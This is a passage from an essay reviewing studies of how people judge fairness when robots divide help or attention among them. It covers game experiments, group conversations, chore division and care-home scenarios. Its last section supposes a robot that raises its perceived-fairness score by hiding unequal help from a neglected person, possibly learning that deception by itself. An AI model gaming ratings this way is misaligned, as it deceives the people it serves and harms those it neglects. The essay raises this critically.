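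Short lists couldn't reveal much about the rule. The average, the product and the lowest rating all put the same five clips first, apart from ties and order. They differ on the sixth:

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 210 | 3 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |

In a further experiment, Masthoff asked people how satisfied they would be with the sequences that different rules produced. Multiplying the ratings did best at satisfying everyone. This is the most direct support for multiplying in any of these studies, but the rule multiplies the viewers' ratings of each clip separately, while Nash welfare for the evening would multiply each viewer's total by the others'.

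The difference changes the result. After the first five clips, John's ratings add up to 41, Adam's to 42 and Mary's to 36. Adding clip A brings the totals to 51, 43 and 46, which gives a higher product than adding clip I or clip G. Leximin also favors clip A. Adam hates it, but he has enjoyed the evening more than the others so far, and it is Mary's favorite. Masthoff's participants seem to have reasoned somewhat like this, since they cared more than expected about showing each person their favorite clip, even if someone else disliked it.

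### What popular choices are evidence of

Yaari and Bar-Hillel treat people's moral judgments as the data that a theory of fair division has to fit. They think we should revise a rule if its results conflict badly with those judgments, though they accept that a good enough theory may eventually lead us to reject some of the judgments. Weidinger and colleagues are more cautious, writing that their results can inform the choice of principles for AI but can't settle it, because the question is about what ought to happen.

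Frohlich and Oppenheimer think agreement has ethical weight only if the people who agreed were impartial, so they checked whether the students' backgrounds could explain their choices. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions and attitudes to risk, yet groups in both places mostly chose a floor. The result is therefore less likely to reflect one culture's politics. It could still reflect an error that both cultures share, and all the participants were university students.

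Impartial people can still be inconsistent. *Biases in choices about fairness* (Michaelson, 2015) presents evidence that several biases known from choices about risk also affect choices about fair distribution, including those behind prospect theory, which holds that people care more about a loss than about an equal gain. If the same division seems fair when described as a gain and unfair when described as a loss, at least one of those judgments is a poor guide to what is fair.

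Some changes of mind are reasonable, however. Whether people need a fruit for its vitamins or just like its taste is a plausible moral reason to divide it differently, so I would count those answers as evidence about what is right. But calling a principle "Principle A" or saying that it helps "the most disadvantaged" changes only the description if people have already seen what the principle does. A preference that depends on the label deserves less weight, unless the label helped people notice something that the bar chart obscured.

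People may also endorse a principle and then reject what it requires. For *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023) ran a large online experiment in which they asked people about principles and also had them choose between income distributions. Circumstances outside the choice could matter too. In *From principles to practice*, Gilgen and Zangger (2025) examine the role of perceived inequality in how people allocate rewards. As well as asking residents whether the robot should "help the worst-off", a designer should show them that this means 15 minutes for Ana and 45 for Ben, and that Ana could have gained far more.

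A choice made in advance is also a limited forecast of what people will accept. In study 2, about a third of the participants who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged changed their minds when the principle would no longer help them, even though they had only a hypothetical bonus to lose. Someone who waits for a robot every day while it helps a neighbor has a stronger reason to object.

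People's choice of a principle can also give a robot reason to follow it without being evidence that the principle is right. If a couple who share a robot agree that it should help whoever is in more pain, it has a good reason to do so, even if most people would have chosen another rule. Unanimous agreement among the people affected is a much stronger reason than a poll of strangers. A majority vote is weaker than unanimous agreement, because nineteen care home residents whom the robot can help quickly could vote to maximize total welfare and leave the twentieth with nothing. Such a vote would be fairer if people voted before they knew what help they would need, but most people who move into a care home already know this.

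## How people judge a robot that favors someone

A resident can agree with a rule in principle and still resent the robot for passing her door. Several research teams have put people in a similar position and asked them how fair the robot was. The answers measure *perceived fairness*, which may not match what any welfare function recommends.

### Playing against a favored opponent

In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues (2026) used Space Invaders, an arcade game in which players shoot at rows of alien ships. In the first of two studies, 40 participants each played three two-minute rounds against a robot called Shutter and earned an extra dollar for every round they won. A second robot, a small humanoid called Nao, shot aliens on either player's side of the screen, and each hit counted toward that player's score.

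Nao divided its help equally in the first round. In each of the other two rounds it favored one player for a minute, either at the start or at the end. Half of the participants were always the favored player, and the other half always saw Nao favor Shutter. After each round, participants watched a recording and rated how fair Nao's support toward them had been up to three different moments, from 1 to 5:

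| When Nao favored someone | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Ratings in the round with equal support averaged 3.35 and stayed steady. When Nao favored someone early and then returned to equal support, ratings rose by 0.30, which could easily be chance (p = 0.95).

Participants were rating everything up to that moment, so their ratings don't necessarily show a failure to forgive. If Nao gave one player all its help in the first minute and half of it in the second, that player still had three quarters of the total, and someone keeping count had good reason not to call this fair. Nao never compensated by favoring the other player in the second minute, so the study doesn't show whether that would have restored the ratings.

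The equal round always came first, so its higher average is hard to interpret. The drops within the other two rounds are better evidence, because Claure and colleagues varied the order of those rounds.

Participants knew whether Nao had favored them or Shutter, but their ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases (p = 0.10). With about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The result also conflicts with the larger Tetris experiment, where players with 90% of the pieces rated the division about as fair as players with half did. One possible reason is that the Space Invaders opponent was a robot, so participants had no need to feel guilty about beating it or embarrassed about losing to it.

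In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) tested whether three judgments could explain the ratings. The judgments, taken from a theory of workplace fairness, were whether the person ended up worse off, whether the robot could have acted differently, and whether it broke a moral norm. The first and third alone predicted the ratings better than all three together.

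### Favoritism that the robot announces

The second study had 36 pairs of people playing side by side for three minutes. They weren't competing, since each player earned $2 for reaching 1,350 points whatever the other did. This time Shutter was the helper, and it followed one of four policies:

- help each player in turn, switching every 15 seconds
- help whoever was at least 50 points behind, and otherwise do nothing
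- help one player for 50 seconds of every minute
- help the other player for 50 seconds of every minute

Claure and colleagues called the first two policies unbiased and the last two biased. They paused the game after each minute and asked each player how fair the robot's actions toward them were. On average, players rated the biased policies 2.87 out of 5 and the unbiased ones 3.71 (p = 0.002).

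The main analysis pooled equal turns with helping the weaker player, so it can't be used to compare the two policies. A designer would most want that comparison, since equal turns equalizes shares, while helping the weaker player is close to maximin applied to the scores. The average for the biased policy also combines players whom the robot favored with players whom it neglected.

Shutter told the players its policy before the game and gave a reason each time it changed sides. Players identified the policy correctly 86% of the time. So people disliked the favoritism even when the robot was open about it. The study didn't include a version in which the robot kept silent about its policy, so we can't tell whether openness helped.

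But Shutter had no good reason to favor a player, unlike a robot that helps Ana because she gains three times as much. The game could have been set up to give it one. Suppose that in the last minute each player needs 200 points more than they would score alone, and the robot can add only 200 in total. Taking turns would then earn nobody a bonus, and helping the weaker player might leave the robot idle. Helping one player throughout would earn that player the $2 bonus. Nobody has asked the other player in such a game whether they consider this fair.

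Average ratings of the biased policies fell from 3.05 to 2.39 once players learned, at the end, who had earned the bonus, while ratings of the unbiased policies hardly changed (3.75 to 3.64). Ratings also varied with players' expectations. Among players who expected an unbiased policy and knew the result, biased policies scored 2.11 and unbiased ones 3.85. Among those who expected bias, the difference (2.66 and 3.43) was not significant.

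Those last comparisons are less reliable than the overall one. Claure and colleagues tried to shape expectations with a practice game, but only 6% of the players the robot had favored in practice expected it to favor them again. The players who expected bias were therefore not a random group.

### What a neglected person infers

Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, offer an explanation for the first study's results. They model a person who watches the robot and tries to work out how much it values each player. If the players are Ana and Ben, the person assumes that the robot maximizes

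α × (Ana's reward) + (1 − α) × (Ben's reward)

and updates their estimate of α after each action. Perceived fairness is highest when the person is confident that α is ½. It starts at a neutral value, because at first the person has no evidence either way.

In simulations, the model's fairness score fell sharply after early favoritism and recovered only a little, as the real ratings did. Ahmad and Fukuchi attribute this pattern to how informative favoritism is. A robot choosing at random would give Ana all of the first ten turns about once in 1,000 tries, but would divide them evenly about a quarter of the time.

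A simpler calculation gives much the same result. It assumes that Ben starts with no idea how often the robot will choose him, so every frequency from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After ten turns that all go to Ana, his best estimate is 8%. After ten more turns divided evenly, it is 27%, still far from half. His estimate stays low because the robot has in fact helped Ana 15 times and him 5 times, not because he is holding a grudge. People may also give unfair actions extra weight, and Ahmad and Fukuchi say that only further studies with people can separate the two explanations.

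The model assumes that a turn is worth the same to both players. When that is false, an impartial robot can look biased. With α at ½, a robot maximizing the sum still gives Ana the whole hour. If Ben sees only how the time was divided, he will conclude that the robot cares about Ana and not about him. An explanation could correct that belief, although he might still think the rule is unfair.

### Team members and onlookers

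Chang and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between a formula for fairness and people's reactions to it. In their cookie-decorating experiments, the first version of a robot designed to be fair tried to balance how much work teammates did on tasks they were good at and on tasks they liked. The simulation predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but six participants gave it an average of 3.33, compared with 2.67 for a purely efficient robot.

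The formula held back the more capable person so that the other could contribute equally, but capable participants wanted more of the work they did best. Participants also considered how hard the tasks were, which the formula did not include.

These reactions led to the version based on equity theory. Seven participants tried it, all as the more skilled teammate and all best at a kind of cookie they disliked. The efficient robot gave them that kind in all eight rounds, and the new robot in 4.4 rounds on average. Their rating of how fairly the robot treated preferences rose from 3.71 to 5.14, but their rating of overall fairness hardly changed. The researchers asked the last four participants which robot they would rather work with again, and two chose each.

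These averages are only suggestive, because they come from six and seven people and Chang and colleagues ran no statistical tests. Participants also always worked with the efficient robot first. The less skilled "teammate" was a program, so the study lacks the view of the person who would have had the most to lose from a rule that rewards skill.

Chang and colleagues think the participants' point of view explains why their results differ from earlier ones. In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Trafton and colleagues, 2021), people judged similar formulas from outside the team, as a supervisor would, and their judgments matched fairness based on capability. A person inside the team may mind being held back more than a supervisor minds seeing it happen. A manager's approval is therefore weak evidence that workers or patients will find a robot fair.

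*Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) compared watching and taking part more directly, though its teams had one person and several robots. Fifty people watched pairs of simulated teams online and chose which team they would rather join. When fairness meant an equal number of subtasks, they chose the fair team 77% of the time. When it meant that everyone traveled the same distance, they chose it 47% of the time, which is close to an even split. Onlookers may notice unequal numbers of subtasks more readily than unequal effort. If so, Ben will find it easier to object to Ana's extra minutes than Ana will to object to losing 90 units of benefit.

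Eleven people then cleared tennis balls off a table with two robot arms, and they preferred the fair teams under both definitions. However, they may have liked doing less work, because on the fair teams they had to pick up one ball instead of two, or the nearest ball instead of the farthest.

The same experiments give better evidence that people want to understand how work is divided. In one of the simulated games, participants chose teams whose movements made each member's job clear more often than teams that were only efficient (111 times to 39).

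### Questions and glances

A robot can favor someone without being told to. In *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot interviewed 35 students in groups of five, as practice for job interviews in German. The robot chose whom to question partly by where it detected a face. Students at one end of the row got less attention, and standing position was the only significant predictor of who was left out, among factors that included gender, age, height and skill in German.

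Arlinghaus and colleagues scored exclusion as 1 minus a person's share of the robot's questions and responses, so an equal share in a group of five gives 0.80. Students with higher scores felt more ignored, and the feeling increased more steeply above 0.894, where a student got less than about half of an equal share. This suggests that people tolerate some inequality before they feel left out. But each session had only eight questions, so a student who was asked one would score 0.875 and a student who was asked none would score 1. The threshold may therefore mostly separate students who were asked a question from those who weren't.

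Students who felt ignored also tended to feel less recognized, which is a harm in itself. Most students correctly attributed being ignored to where they had stood, but seven thought the content of their answers had mattered more. People who don't know why a robot ignores them may conclude that they did something wrong.

The proposed remedy is for the robot to address whoever has received the least attention so far, breaking ties at random. This is roughly leximin applied to shares of attention, and it needs only a count for each person. The researchers haven't reported a test of it, but *Moderating Group Conversation Dynamics with Social Robots* (2024) describes a robot that chose whom to address in groups of four students based on data about who had been talking. Attention became more balanced and fewer subgroups formed.

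However, a group doesn't always want a robot to give everyone equal attention. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) summarizes an experiment by Matsuyama and colleagues in which a robot drew a silent third person into a conversation between two others. Participants thought this was more appropriate after the other two had had two exchanges than after one. The review also describes work by Mutlu and colleagues in which a robot playing a travel agent used its gaze to signal who was part of the conversation. People liked the robot more if it acknowledged them at all, even as bystanders, so a robot that can't help Ben yet can at least acknowledge him while he waits.

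People may also correct a robot's favoritism themselves. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots that approach groups unprompted, finds that the most common failure is to engage one person and ignore the rest. It cites a study in which the included people redirected their choices toward the person the robot had excluded. Some of the interviewed students likewise encouraged neglected classmates to speak. This helps the group, but it could hide the robot's failure from anyone who measures only how the neglected person feels.

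### Agreeing on a division

In the studies so far, a robot or its programmers picked the rule. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, compared this with letting people settle the matter themselves. They first had 55 participants use the website Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game. Its algorithms come with mathematical guarantees, such as envy-free rents. Still, 30% of participants rated their own result 4 or lower out of 7, and 36% rated the group's result that low. (Lee and Baykal call these ratings "less than fair", but they include people who chose the neutral midpoint.)

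Participants gave several reasons:

- About two thirds said that an even division mattered, even if an uneven one matched everyone's preferences. One person who had received more called it nice but "also not fair".
- Some wanted to give way to people who had less money or stronger feelings, which the website didn't allow for.
- Many struggled to turn preferences into numbers. The chores page asked how many times they would do one chore to avoid another, and an extreme answer could distort everyone's result.
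- Some misreported their preferences to get what they wanted, to help others or to avoid competition, and couldn't predict the effect.

The guarantees hold only for the numbers people enter, so a division can satisfy the theorem and still fail to match what people want. Some complaints would remain even if the numbers were accurate, because a person who thinks everyone should do the same amount of work rejects the standard itself.

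In a second study, 103 people divided real chores in a kitchen laboratory and then did them. Some groups used the Spliddit algorithm to divide the chores, and others talked for up to ten minutes. People rated their own share 6.00 out of 7 after a discussion and 4.76 after using the algorithm. They also rated the group's division as fairer after a discussion. Doing the chores didn't change these opinions.

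Interviews suggest why. People who had volunteered for a job felt responsible for the result, even when it was the worst one. They also assumed that the others were content because the others had agreed. About a quarter said they had compromised for the group, for example by washing dishes when nobody wanted to.

This doesn't show that the discussions produced better divisions. Someone who talks a shy housemate into mopping the floor may sincerely report that the result was fair. When judging the group's result, people who described themselves as influential in groups rated discussion much higher, while those who described themselves as less influential rated the two methods about the same. In the first study, a quarter of participants valued Spliddit because it spared them an awkward conversation.

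Discussion lets people learn what others want, influence the decision and change the division itself, and Lee and Baykal's experiment can't show which of these raised the ratings. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes whether people think they had enough information, whether they approve of the process, and whether they find the result appropriate overall.

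Twenty care home residents could discuss the robot's rule once and challenge particular decisions later, since they can't meet every time two of them call it. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) proposes a similar process. An institution first approves a short list of rules, such as most urgent first or first come, first served. Staff choose one for a shift, and the robot tells anyone it makes wait which rule it is following. The person waiting can't change the rule but can ask for a reason or call a member of staff, and the robot keeps a record.

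In Ng's example, a station robot helps a distressed person who has lost a wallet before a tourist who wants directions. It tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will come back. This robot treats people more consistently than one that changes its rule for whoever objects loudest. Ng hasn't tested the design and warns that some people will find it harder than others to challenge the robot's decisions. The tourist also has no part in writing the robot's list of priorities, so people who live with a robot should have more say than the tourist does.

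### Should a robot aim to seem fair?

If people care about these things, a designer might have the robot maximize perceived fairness directly. Ahmad and Fukuchi suggest that resource distribution algorithms could use their model, which would let a robot predict how its actions will affect people's opinion of it. This has some merit because feeling ignored is unpleasant, and people who distrust a robot may stop using it. Complaints can also reveal a mistake in the robot's estimate of what someone needs.

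A robot can raise its ratings by changing what people see. Suppose it maximizes Ana's and Ben's total benefit, minus 2 units for every minute by which Ben thinks their times differ. If Ben sees everything, the best plan is 30 minutes each, which scores 120. If Ana's door is closed and Ben notices only a third of the time the robot spends with her, the best plan is 45 minutes for her and 15 for him. Ben believes they each got 15 minutes, so there is no penalty and the score rises to 150. He gets half as much benefit as before but is just as satisfied with the division.

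The robot could learn to deceive him without being programmed to. A learning algorithm that tries different routes and schedules would favor the ones that earn better ratings, whether they make the division fairer or just hide an unfair one better.

The experiments suggest several ways this could happen. Tetris players who received a tenth of the pieces thought they had received about a quarter, so people can overlook much of an imbalance even when nobody hides it. In the second Space Invaders study, players rated biased policies higher before they knew the outcome, so a robot could get better ratings by hiding results. It could also get them by teaching people to expect little. Attention might also substitute for help. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 students each searched for hidden cubes with a robotic dog that was either attentive or inattentive, and either competent or incompetent.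 The paper's title sums up the result as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong".

Maximizing ratings would be unfair to some people even if the robot hid nothing. A resident who complains about every delay would get more help than one who is used to waiting. A resident with dementia may not remember that the robot skipped her yesterday, so neglecting her would barely lower its ratings.

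It is safer to choose the division on other grounds and use ratings to check it. The designer can then show people the rule and a record of who got what before asking how fair the robot was. Hiding time from Ben no longer helps the robot's ratings if he will see the record before he answers. A persuasive explanation can still win approval for a bad rule, though, and privacy may limit what the robot can reveal about Ana's care. If residents can't judge the record themselves, a relative or nurse would have to review it for them.
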